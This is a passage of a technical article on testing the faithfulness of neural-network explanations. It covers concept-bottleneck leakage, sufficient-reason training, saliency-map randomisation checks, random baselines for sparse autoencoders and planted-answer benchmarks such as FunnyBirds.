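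Ordinary accuracy figures can show no sign of leakage. Parisini and colleagues trained two models on pictures of simple solids, and both had perfect concept accuracy and performed almost equally well on the task. When the researchers replaced the predicted concept scores with the true concepts, one model matched a classifier trained on those concepts, while the other fell 67 percentage points below it. Leakage was generally worse when training gave little weight to the concept labels, when the list of concepts was incomplete, and when the second stage was too simple for the task.

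### Removing leakage or controlling it

The safest fix is to round each score to 0 or 1 and train the second stage on the true labels, so that it never learns to use hidden information. In *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) instead add a training penalty that pushes each part of the representation to keep only the information relevant to its own concept.

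Such repairs reduce accuracy when the list of concepts is incomplete. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) reports a test that kept 22 of the 112 bird attributes. An independently trained bottleneck correctly classified 47.6 per cent of photographs, while a model with 500 extra unlabelled activations beside the concepts reached 73.3 per cent.

Such a model could predict without using its concepts. To prevent this, Espinosa Zarlenga also penalised the errors it made when the true concepts replaced its scores. The model then responded well to corrections, and on average 4.3 of its five largest weights for each species matched those of the bottleneck without leakage, compared with 2.0 without the penalty.

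Parisini and colleagues are more sceptical of training on corrections. In two of five datasets, they found that it made models store extra information about the label in the representation that a correct concept value selects. When a user corrects such a model, it improves partly because of this extra information. They advise against a concept-based approach if the concepts are insufficient and no more are available.

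The disagreement is largely about what the explanation is for. Espinosa Zarlenga's model is better for someone who wants an accurate classifier that accepts corrections. But the gap of about 26 points between the two models must come mostly from information that no named concept represents, so an auditor can't get the whole reason for a decision from the list of concepts.

### Returning a sufficient reason

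All the designs so far explain a prediction by adding up contributions. In *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025) instead trained networks to return a *sufficient reason*, a set of inputs that keeps the prediction the same when the other inputs change. Suppose the toy network answers "dog" whenever its output is at least 4. With all four regions present, x1 and x2 together are a sufficient reason, but neither is sufficient alone. The sufficient reason shows that x1 and x2 act jointly, which the scores 2, 2, 1, 0 do not show.

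Finding the smallest sufficient reason for a finished network is computationally intractable in general, and so is finding a good approximation. Bassan and colleagues' method, *sufficient subset training*, makes the network learn to produce one:

1. The network receives an image and gives two outputs: the usual prediction and a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel.
2. Pixels with a number of at least 0.5 form the proposed reason.
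3. The method keeps those pixels, changes the others and runs the network again.
4. Training minimises the error of the first prediction, the disagreement between the two predictions, and the size of the reason.

The second pass can blank out the other pixels, replace them at random, or search for the small changes most likely to alter the prediction. The table gives results for the third option on handwritten digits (MNIST) and ImageNet. The first three methods search for a reason in ordinary networks after training.

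| Method | Share of image kept, MNIST | Reason was sufficient, MNIST | Share of image kept, ImageNet | Reason was sufficient, ImageNet | Seconds per image, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors | 9.0% | 97.5% | 20.3% | 88.9% | 119 |
| SIS | 2.4% | 98.1% | 0.15% | 77.3% | 262 |
| Gradient search | 40.4% | 97.6% | 79.0% | 90.9% | 267 |
| Sufficient subset training | 1.4% | 99.3% | 0.46% | 80.9% | about 0.0001 |

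The built-in explanations were far faster to produce and did best on the MNIST digits. On ImageNet they were much smaller than those from Anchors and gradient search, but less often sufficient. Accuracy rose by 0.15 percentage points on MNIST and fell by 4.7 points on ImageNet. On two language tasks it fell by less than one point, but the explanations included between 29 and 54 per cent of the text. Training takes at least twice as much computation because of the second pass.

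The tiny reasons are less impressive than they look, because the other pixels could change by at most 0.12, which left most of the picture visible. If a network resisted all such changes, any subset of pixels would count as sufficient, even an empty one. When Bassan and colleagues trained a digit network with the other pixels blanked out, its reasons grew from 1.4 to 23.7 per cent of the image. With blanking, however, the network could learn to encode the label in its choice of pixels. Comparing each reason with a random subset of the same size would help with the first problem, and showing the kept pixels to a separately trained classifier would help with the second.

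### Reading regions from the same forward pass

Most concept bottlenecks don't show where in the image a concept appears. Eisenberg and colleagues' classifier, SEG-MIL-CBM, builds its prediction from regions. CLIP selects concepts that fit the image, a detector called GroundingDINO finds a box for each, and SAM outlines what is in the box. The classifier then gives each segment i a set of concept scores zᵢ and combines the segments into a score for each class y:

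score for y = Σᵢ αᵢ,ᵧ·(wᵧ·zᵢ + bᵧ)

The attention weight αᵢ,ᵧ sets how much segment i counts, and wᵧ contains the class's weight for each concept. If two segments have attention weights of 0.7 and 0.3 and score 6 and 1, they contribute 4.2 and 0.3. The explanation shows these contributions and the concepts behind them. It omits the constant bᵧ because bᵧ isn't evidence from the image.

To test the ranking of segments, the researchers removed or restored segments in 3,000 bird photographs and ran the classifier again each time.

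| Segments ranked by | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Label unchanged with only the top segment | Label changed without the top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution to the score | 0.444 | 0.670 | 90.5% | 22.2% |
| Attention weight alone | 0.445 | 0.670 | 90.5% | 22.2% |
| CLIP's score | 0.486 | 0.656 | 84.9% | 17.6% |
| Area | 0.475 | 0.657 | 84.8% | 18.3% |
| Random order | 0.555 | 0.620 | 68.2% | 6.9% |

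The contributions and attention alone tied for the best ranking, so the test supports the choice of regions but not the concept names. Eisenberg and colleagues tested the names separately by comparing them with human labels for the birds' attributes. On a scale where a perfect ranking scores 100, the concept contributions scored 18.4, names ranked by attention alone scored 17.1, and random names scored 11.2. The gain over attention is small, and attention did better on the five highest-ranked attributes. The concept scores are also continuous, so they can leak information like those of any other bottleneck.

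The classifier correctly labelled 78.5 per cent of ImageNet photographs, 1.7 points below the plain linear classifier. It was also tested on Waterbirds, a dataset in which most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land. On the hardest combination of bird and background, it scored 72.0 per cent, compared with 65.1 for the next best concept model and 60.0 for an ordinary classifier. However, its average accuracy was 85.7 per cent, compared with 97.3 for the ordinary classifier. A method designed only to avoid relying on shortcuts such as the background scored 92.9 on the hardest combination, but it does not explain its predictions.

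Eisenberg and colleagues point out that the classifier inherits the segmenter's mistakes. If SAM misses the bird or merges it with the water, no later step can separate them, and the explanation will accurately show that the prediction used a badly drawn region. The design removes the surrogate but still depends on outside models for its units.

### Detecting both faults

An analyst can test prototypes by making harmless changes to the input, such as recompressing a photograph, adjusting its brightness or adding faint noise, and checking whether each prototype still matches the same part with about the same similarity. The analyst can also look at the patches from the whole dataset that best match a prototype. Chen and colleagues found that these patches generally showed the same thing, such as the heads of black-footed albatrosses. If the patches have nothing visible in common, or all come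 from one camera, the picture of the prototype is misleading.

To test for leakage, the analyst needs some images with true concept labels. The first check is to train a classifier, preferably a flexible one, on those labels alone. If the full network is clearly more accurate, it is probably using information that the concepts leave out. The second check is to replace the network's concept scores with the true labels. In the toy example, this lowers accuracy from 100 to 50 per cent. A drop in accuracy is strong evidence of leakage, but a network can leak without one, especially if it was trained on corrections. The analyst can then use Parisini and colleagues' measure to find which concepts leak most and are therefore riskiest to correct.

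### When to retrain

Retraining makes the most sense when people will use the explanations repeatedly and act on them. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 705 people, who judged either whether emails were fraudulent or which of two species a sparrow belonged to. Each person classified ten items, and the model was right on eight of them.

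| Help from the model | Correct, emails | Correct, sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Label only | 81% | 79% |
| Label and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Label and concepts that the user can change | 83% | 83% |

Neither form of concept support was significantly better overall than the label alone. About a third of the people who could change concepts never did. On the sparrow task, those who changed them were right 86 per cent of the time, significantly more often than people who saw only the label, though they may also have been more motivated. The email task showed no such gain; its concepts, such as "time pressure", are more a matter of opinion. Bogani and colleagues conclude that bottlenecks are most likely to help when users find the task difficult, can easily recognise the concepts and are willing to change them.

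A hospital that already records clinical features for every scan meets most of these conditions and has already paid for the labels. The case for this approach is weaker if the concepts are vague or incomplete, or if losing a few points of accuracy would be dangerous. Retraining can't explain a decision that an existing network has already made, because it produces a different network, which may reach the same decision for other reasons.

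## Testing whether the explanation depends on what the network learned

Looking at an explanation is a poor way to judge whether it depends on the network. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) showed this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* by comparing explanations with the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces the outlines in a photograph. An edge detector uses no neural network, but its output can look much like a map of the pixels that led a network to recognise a bird. A better test is to replace what the network learned with random numbers and see whether the explanation changes. An analyst can then replace what the explainer learned with random numbers too, and finally try the method on a task with a known answer.

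### Randomising the weights

Adebayo and colleagues proposed two tests for saliency maps, which are heat maps of the pixels that matter to a classifier. In the first, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers and generated a new map for the same image. Random weights contain nothing the network learned, so a map that stays the same can't reflect what the network learned. They randomised the layers one after another, from output to input, and compared the maps at each stage.

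In the second test, researchers shuffle the labels of the training images and train a new network until it has memorised more than 95 per cent of the shuffled labels. If a method gave the same maps for a network trained on real diagnoses and one trained on shuffled diagnoses, its maps would explain nothing about how a scan relates to a disease.

The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed both tests, but guided backpropagation failed. It works like the gradient but discards negative values at each ReLU, and its maps hardly changed even when every layer was random. Earlier theoretical work had found that guided backpropagation partly reconstructs the input image, which would explain why its maps look sharp. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies guided backpropagation's maps by Grad-CAM's, also failed.

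Integrated gradients and gradient times input still showed the outline of a bird after several blocks of layers had random weights, because both methods multiply by the pixel values. But the signs of the scores changed. When the researchers kept the signs when ranking the pixels, the correlation between the old and new rankings fell to zero almost at once.

The toy network shows why the signs matter. Suppose we replace its output weights of 4 and 1 with random numbers that happen to be −4 and −1. The gradients change from 4, 4, 1, 0 to −4, −4, −1, 0, which reverses the ranking. A heat map that shows only the size of each gradient would look the same, so the method would seem to fail.

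### Corrections to the saliency-map test

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) later found faults in the test itself. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, they cite a follow-up study in which integrated gradients passed once the signs of its attributions were kept. They also identify two deeper problems.

Randomising only the top layers should leave part of a faithful explanation unchanged. In the toy network, x4 has no connection to either neuron, so its gradient stays at 0 whatever the output weights are. Binder and colleagues saw the same effect when they randomised everything after layer 12 in VGG-16, a convolutional classifier. Layer-wise relevance propagation still assigned little relevance to grass or the surface of a lake, because the untouched layers barely responded to them. In a ResNet-34, connections that skip over layers preserved even more. Randomising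 one layer left the scores for the 1,000 labels clearly correlated with the original scores.

The other problem is that noisy maps score well on the test. A common measure of how alike two maps are, *structural similarity* (SSIM), depends on how their values vary together. Two maps of unrelated random numbers have almost no similarity, so an explainer that drew a new random map each time would get a nearly perfect score. Gradients of ReLU networks are noisy, which helps them pass. When Binder and colleagues instead blurred the areas that each map ranked highest and measured the effect on the classifier, guided backpropagation did better than the plain gradient and integrated gradients. This result doesn't fully vindicate guided backpropagation, since a map that traces the image may do well on such a test just because most outlines in a photograph belong to the labelled object.

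The choice of task can also make a method wrongly fail the test. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, note that a handwritten digit is the only thing in its image, so a trained network and a random one may both respond to it, and their correct maps may look alike. They trained a network to detect whether the bottom half of a digit was missing. On this task, guided backpropagation gave clearly different maps for the trained and random networks. They also added a shape beside the digit and trained one network to name the shape and another to name the digit. Guided backpropagation gave accurate maps in this experiment.

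Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, suggest two fixes. The first averages each map over 50 slightly noisy copies of the image before comparing, and randomises the layers from the input upwards. The gradient methods then scored worse, as expected if noise had been improving their scores. But the largest gap in similarity between methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on a VGG-16, and from 0.50 to 0.46 on a ResNet-18. The noise that averaging removes therefore accounts for only about a tenth of the gap.

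The second repair randomises the whole network at once and measures how much more disordered the map becomes:

score = (entropy of the random network's map − entropy of the original map) / (entropy of the original map)

*Entropy* here measures how evenly the pixels' scores spread over a set of value ranges. If three-quarters of the pixels fall in one range and a quarter in another, the entropy is 0.56. If randomizing the network's weights spreads the pixels evenly over four ranges, the entropy rises to 1.39, and the method's score is 1.47. Hedström and colleagues applied this test to ten methods on four combinations of network and dataset. No method was consistently best, and no map became as disordered as random numbers.

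Researchers still use the 2018 test, and it still finds problems. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) reports that maps from a variant of relevance propagation were insensitive to the last three layers of a VGG-16, and traces this to values that grow out of control as they pass back through the network. Passing the test is less informative than failing it. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) takes low similarity after randomisation as a sign that its maps show what the model sees, but the maps could change for many other reasons. *Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations* (2021) found that every method it compared passed on a synthetic dataset, so the test gave no reason to prefer one. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* calls both of the original tests necessary but not sufficient.

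When applying the test to LIME, the analyst should first measure how similar the explanations from two runs on the trained network are, then check whether the similarity between the trained and random networks' explanations is clearly lower. Two runs of LIME on the same network can disagree, as Tan and colleagues found, so a low similarity between the trained and random networks' explanations may only reflect LIME's sampling.

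### Running the method on an untrained network

Randomising a network's weights tests whether an individual explanation changes. Even if it does, the explanation of the random network can look as meaningful as that of the trained one. This is a particular risk for methods that search for readable units, since a large enough search will usually find some even in a random network.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They also trained autoencoders on three kinds of random network:

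- a model with every weight replaced by random numbers of the same average size and spread
- the same, but with the trained word embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the input, left in place
- the original model as it was before training began

As a control, they fed the trained model a new random vector each time a token appeared, so that no word had a consistent representation.

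A language model wrote descriptions of 100 features from each autoencoder. The same model then used each description to judge whether the tokens marked in a text were the ones where the feature was active. At the largest model size tested, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The gap between trained and random networks was wider in small models, which fits other researchers' earlier finding that such scores distinguish trained one-layer models from random ones.

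An autoencoder can find a "Paris" feature even in the random network used as a control, probably because the network gives the word the same input vector each time and later layers transform that vector without erasing it. A language model can then describe it correctly, even though the feature comes from the text rather than from training.

Heap and colleagues found that the entropy of each feature's activation across different tokens does distinguish the trained networks from the random ones. A feature that is active only on "Paris" has an entropy of 0, while one that is equally active on eight different words has an entropy of 3 bits. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later features represent more abstract ideas. In the random models, it was generally lower and didn't rise this way. But high entropy alone is not a sign of abstraction, since the meaningless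 control had the highest entropy.

The study shows that a high average readability score isn't evidence that autoencoders have found something in a trained model. As Heap and colleagues say, it doesn't show that autoencoders find nothing there.

### A statistical test against random networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found areas of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because the researchers had tested thousands of locations without correcting for chance. The paper proposes guarding against similar errors in explaining neural networks by running the whole method on many random networks and measuring how often it does as well as on the real one.

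p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

B is the number of random networks. If 7 of 100 match or beat the trained network, p is 8/101, or about 0.08, which is too high for most scientists to rule out chance. With 20 random networks, the lowest possible p is 1/21, or about 0.048, which is just below the usual threshold of 0.05.

The paper applies this test to *probes*, which are simple models trained to read a property from a network's activations. It compares each probe with guessing and then with probes on 100 random networks.

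| Property and network | Compared with guessing | Compared with random networks |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a film review is positive, BERT | Every layer does much better | No layer is clearly better |
| Parts of speech, BERT | Layers do better | Only the middle layers are clearly better |
| Where a named place is, Pythia 160M | Every layer does much better | The final layers are clearly better |

Reviews contain words such as "terrible", and random layers preserve enough of this information for a probe to use. The first row therefore doesn't show that BERT, a language model from 2018, learned nothing about sentiment. The useful quantity is how much training adds. For place names, the trained word embeddings alone accounted for about 45 per cent of the variation in location. Passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38 per cent, while the trained layers raised it slightly.

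Instead of using random weights as the comparison, an analyst can randomise one block of layers, shuffle the labels, use an early checkpoint from training or randomly rotate the activations at one layer. The right choice depends on the claim being tested, and some of these options take a single run of the network or less. Rotation mixes the neurons but preserves all the distances between activations, so a claim about single neurons should fail, while a linear probe should do about as well as before.

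Beating random networks doesn't show that an explanation is the only one that fits. The paper gives an example in which two internal units, A and B, both copy the input, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. Switching off either unit leaves the output correct, so A alone seems to explain it, and so does B alone. Both explanations would pass this test, and a random network would fail it. Forcing A to 1 when the input is 0 tells them apart, because the output becomes 1, which an explanation that mentions only B can't predict.

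### Replacing the explainer's learned parts

An explainer that has its own trained parts needs the same treatment. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders with 73,728 features on one layer of Gemma 2 2B, a small open language model from Google. They then built three versions in which part of the dictionary was random:

- In the *frozen decoder*, the direction of each feature is random. Training adjusts only what activates it.
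- In the *frozen encoder*, random weights determine what activates each feature. Training adjusts only the threshold and the direction.
- In the *soft-frozen decoder*, directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

The best of these scored close to normal autoencoders: 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. Probing tests whether a single feature can identify a concept such as sentiment. The editing test changes one fact about a subject, such as the country a city is in, and checks that other facts about the subject stay the same.

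These figures slightly overstate how good the random dictionaries are, because the figures come from different versions. The table gives results for one popular design, BatchTopK, with about 160 features active at a time.

| Dictionary | Variance explained | Probing, one feature | Probing, five features | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
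| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

No random version matched the trained dictionary on every measure. Across three layers in two language models, the trained dictionaries explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons, and did significantly better on probing in 21 and on editing in 20. Guessing gives a score of about 0.5 on both interpretability and probing. Above that baseline, the random versions achieved about 93 per cent of the trained ones' score on interpretability and 86 per cent on probing, which is still uncomfortably close for a method meant to learn the right directions.

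The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. A direction of length 1 that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point can have a cosine of up to 0.6 with a perpendicular direction. Two random directions in a 2,304-dimensional space typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so each feature has room to learn a good deal. When Korznikov and colleagues raised the minimum cosine from 0.8 to 0.95, which lowers the 0.6 to about 0.31, the editing score fell only from 0.73 to 0.68. It fell to 0.55 when the directions were completely frozen. Small learned adjustments therefore seem to account for much of the soft-frozen decoder's advantage over the frozen one. Even the frozen decoder in the table depends partly on the network, because its random directions follow the overall spread of the network's activations.

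A random dictionary can do this well because it contains so many directions. Suppose a layer has two neurons and the dictionary has 36 directions, one every 10 degrees. Any activation lies within 5 degrees of one of them, so a single feature accounts for at least 99 per cent of its squared length, whatever the activation represents. Real layers have far more dimensions, but each reconstruction can combine 160 features from a dictionary of tens of thousands. Some features will also correlate with a given concept by chance, which improves the dictionary's probing results.

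Korznikov and colleagues tested whether autoencoders recover the right features by making artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. In the more realistic version, some features were much more common than others. Four autoencoder designs each explained about 71 per cent of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43 per cent. Almost all the recovered features were common. The rarest features in the data appeared about three times in a million samples, so learning them would have improved an autoencoder's reconstruction very little. Autoencoders may therefore miss features behind rare but dangerous behaviour.

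On artificial data in which every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 per cent of the features, while BatchTopK found 3 out of 3,200. TopK's success didn't carry over to real activations, where partly random versions of it remained competitive with the trained one.

Korznikov and colleagues recommend that anyone proposing a new dictionary train the three random versions alongside it and report the gap on each measure. Each of their autoencoders took about 12 hours to train on one high-end processor, so this is practical for a small model. Comparing against a random version also works for explainers without a dictionary, as Kumar and Ahuja showed in their test with random importances.

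### Planting the right answer

Random baselines can show that a test is too easy, but not which explanation is correct. To determine that, researchers need a task where they control what the network can use. In *FunnyBirds*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) made 50,500 computer-generated images of 50 imaginary bird species, each with its own combination of beak, eyes, feet, tail and wings. The images vary in lighting and viewpoint and have random objects in the background. A human expert identified 97.4 per cent of the test birds correctly.

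Removing a bird's beak in this dataset means redrawing the bird without it, so there is no black patch to confuse the network. The training images also include birds with missing parts, for which the correct answer is every species that fits the remaining parts. This avoids the main weakness of the insertion and deletion tests, which is that they show a network images unlike any it has seen.

Six tests compare an explanation with what happens when parts disappear:

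| Test | What a good explanation does |
|---|---|
| Synthetic data check | Marks a set of parts that is enough to identify the species |
| Preservation | Marks parts that keep the prediction the same when only they remain |
| Deletion | Marks parts whose removal changes the prediction |
| Irrelevant parts | Leaves out parts that don't matter |
| Single deletion | Scores each part in line with the effect of removing it |
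| Target sensitivity | Highlights different parts when explaining different species |

Suppose a beak and tail are enough to identify a species, and an explanation marks the beak and wings. It includes one of the two necessary parts, so it scores 0.5 on the synthetic data check. An explanation that marks every part would score 1, so the test for irrelevant parts is also needed.

Hesse and colleagues compare different kinds of explanation by converting each one into scores for the five parts, for example by adding up a heat map's values within the beak. The scores put heat maps computed after training on the same scale as explanations built into a network, such as prototypes. Hesse and colleagues used them to evaluate 24 combinations of network and method. They caution that the comparison isn't entirely fair, because there is more than one reasonable way to convert an explanation.

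The correct answer is also less certain than "ground truth" suggests. The dataset determines which parts are enough to identify a bird, but a network may use more parts than it needs. The single deletion test treats parts as independent. In the toy network, its ground truth would be 4, 4, 1, 0, the effects of hiding one region at a time, even though x1 and x2 contribute only together.

Newer benchmarks apply the same idea to dictionaries. SynthSAEBench (2026) plants features that tend to occur together, as real features do. Korznikov and colleagues tested their four designs on it with 20 features active at a time. The average cosine similarity between each true feature and its nearest match was 0.64 for TopK and between 0.31 and 0.44 for the others, even though all four explained at least 77 per cent of the variance.

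Tests with planted answers evaluate an explanation method without testing the network an analyst needs to explain. A method that fails on imaginary birds deserves little trust on medical scans, but a method that succeeds on the birds could still fail on the scans, which may involve cues that have no clear location or that depend on each other.

### Explanations of good and bad networks

Whether a poor network's explanation also looks poor depends on where the explanation's units come from. Suppose the toy network's four regions are a dog's head, its body, the grass and the sky. For the original network, their Shapley values are 2, 2, 1 and 0. For a network that learned to rely only on grass, with an output of 5·x3, they are 0, 0, 5 and 0. For an untrained network, they might be 0.3, −0.2, 0.1 and 0.4.

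A segmentation model such as SAM would draw the same four outlines in every case. The scores still show the difference if the reader can see the numbers, but many displays rescale each map so that its highest score gets the brightest colour. The untrained network's sky would then look as important as the second network's grass, although the sky's score is less than a tenth as high.

| What the explanation uses | Untrained network | Network that learned a shortcut | Well-trained network |
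|---|---|---|---|
| Regions from an outside segmenter | Neat outlines with arbitrary scores | Neat outlines; the shortcut shows up only if a region isolates it | Neat outlines, with high scores for the relevant objects |
| Pixels scored by gradients | Noise, or the shape of the image if the method multiplies by pixel values | The shortcut, if it has a location | The relevant object, often with some noise |
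| Features from a dictionary | Many readable features, mostly for single words | A feature for the shortcut, if the dictionary finds it | More abstract features in later layers |
| Labels from an outside language model | Fluent | Fluent | Fluent |

Yona and Greenfeld placed two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon. They trained a ResNet-18 to name only the object from one group, here the espresso, and it was right about 77 per cent of the time. In their examples, gradient maps of this network highlighted only the espresso. Maps of an untrained ResNet-18 highlighted both photographs, as did maps of one trained only to classify ordinary photographs. An outside segmenter would have outlined both objects for all three networks. The evidence is a handful of maps rather than a measurement, but it shows that an explanation depends on what the network learned to do as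 well as on how much training it had.

A doctor explaining a decision to a patient may reasonably see it as a defect that the explanation depends on what the network learned, since the patient needs to see whole organs, not the fragments a weak classifier responds to. But an auditor is looking for those fragments, like the hands in Grobrügge and colleagues' frog photographs.

An explanation that uses units from inside the network can also fail to reveal a bad representation. Hoffmann and colleagues' prototypes showed bird parts even though the network relied on JPEG compression. Compression affects the whole image, so no region could reveal that reliance, whether the region came from the network or a segmenter.

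### How the last layer was trained

Even two networks that always give the same probabilities can have different explanations. Most classifiers turn scores into probabilities with the *softmax* function, which depends only on the differences between the scores. Suppose the toy network gives an image a score of 5 for "dog" and, through a second output, −1 for "cat". The difference is 6, so the probability of "dog" is 99.8 per cent. Adding 3·x4 to both scores gives 8 and 2. This leaves the difference and the probability unchanged, but the gradient of the "dog" score for x4 rises from 0 to 3. An explanation of that score would now rank x4 above x3.

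Training on softmax probabilities does not prevent this, because the two networks make identical predictions and so have the same error. Training each label as a separate yes-or-no question would prevent it, because the probability of "cat" would then depend only on the score for "cat". For a photograph of a dog, that probability would rise from 27 to 88 per cent, which training would penalise heavily. The choice of training objective for the last layer can therefore affect how clean an explanation looks, even if it does not affect accuracy.

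An analyst who can't retrain the network can explain the difference between two scores instead of a single score. The 3·x4 term then cancels, so x4 gets no credit for the choice of "dog" over "cat".
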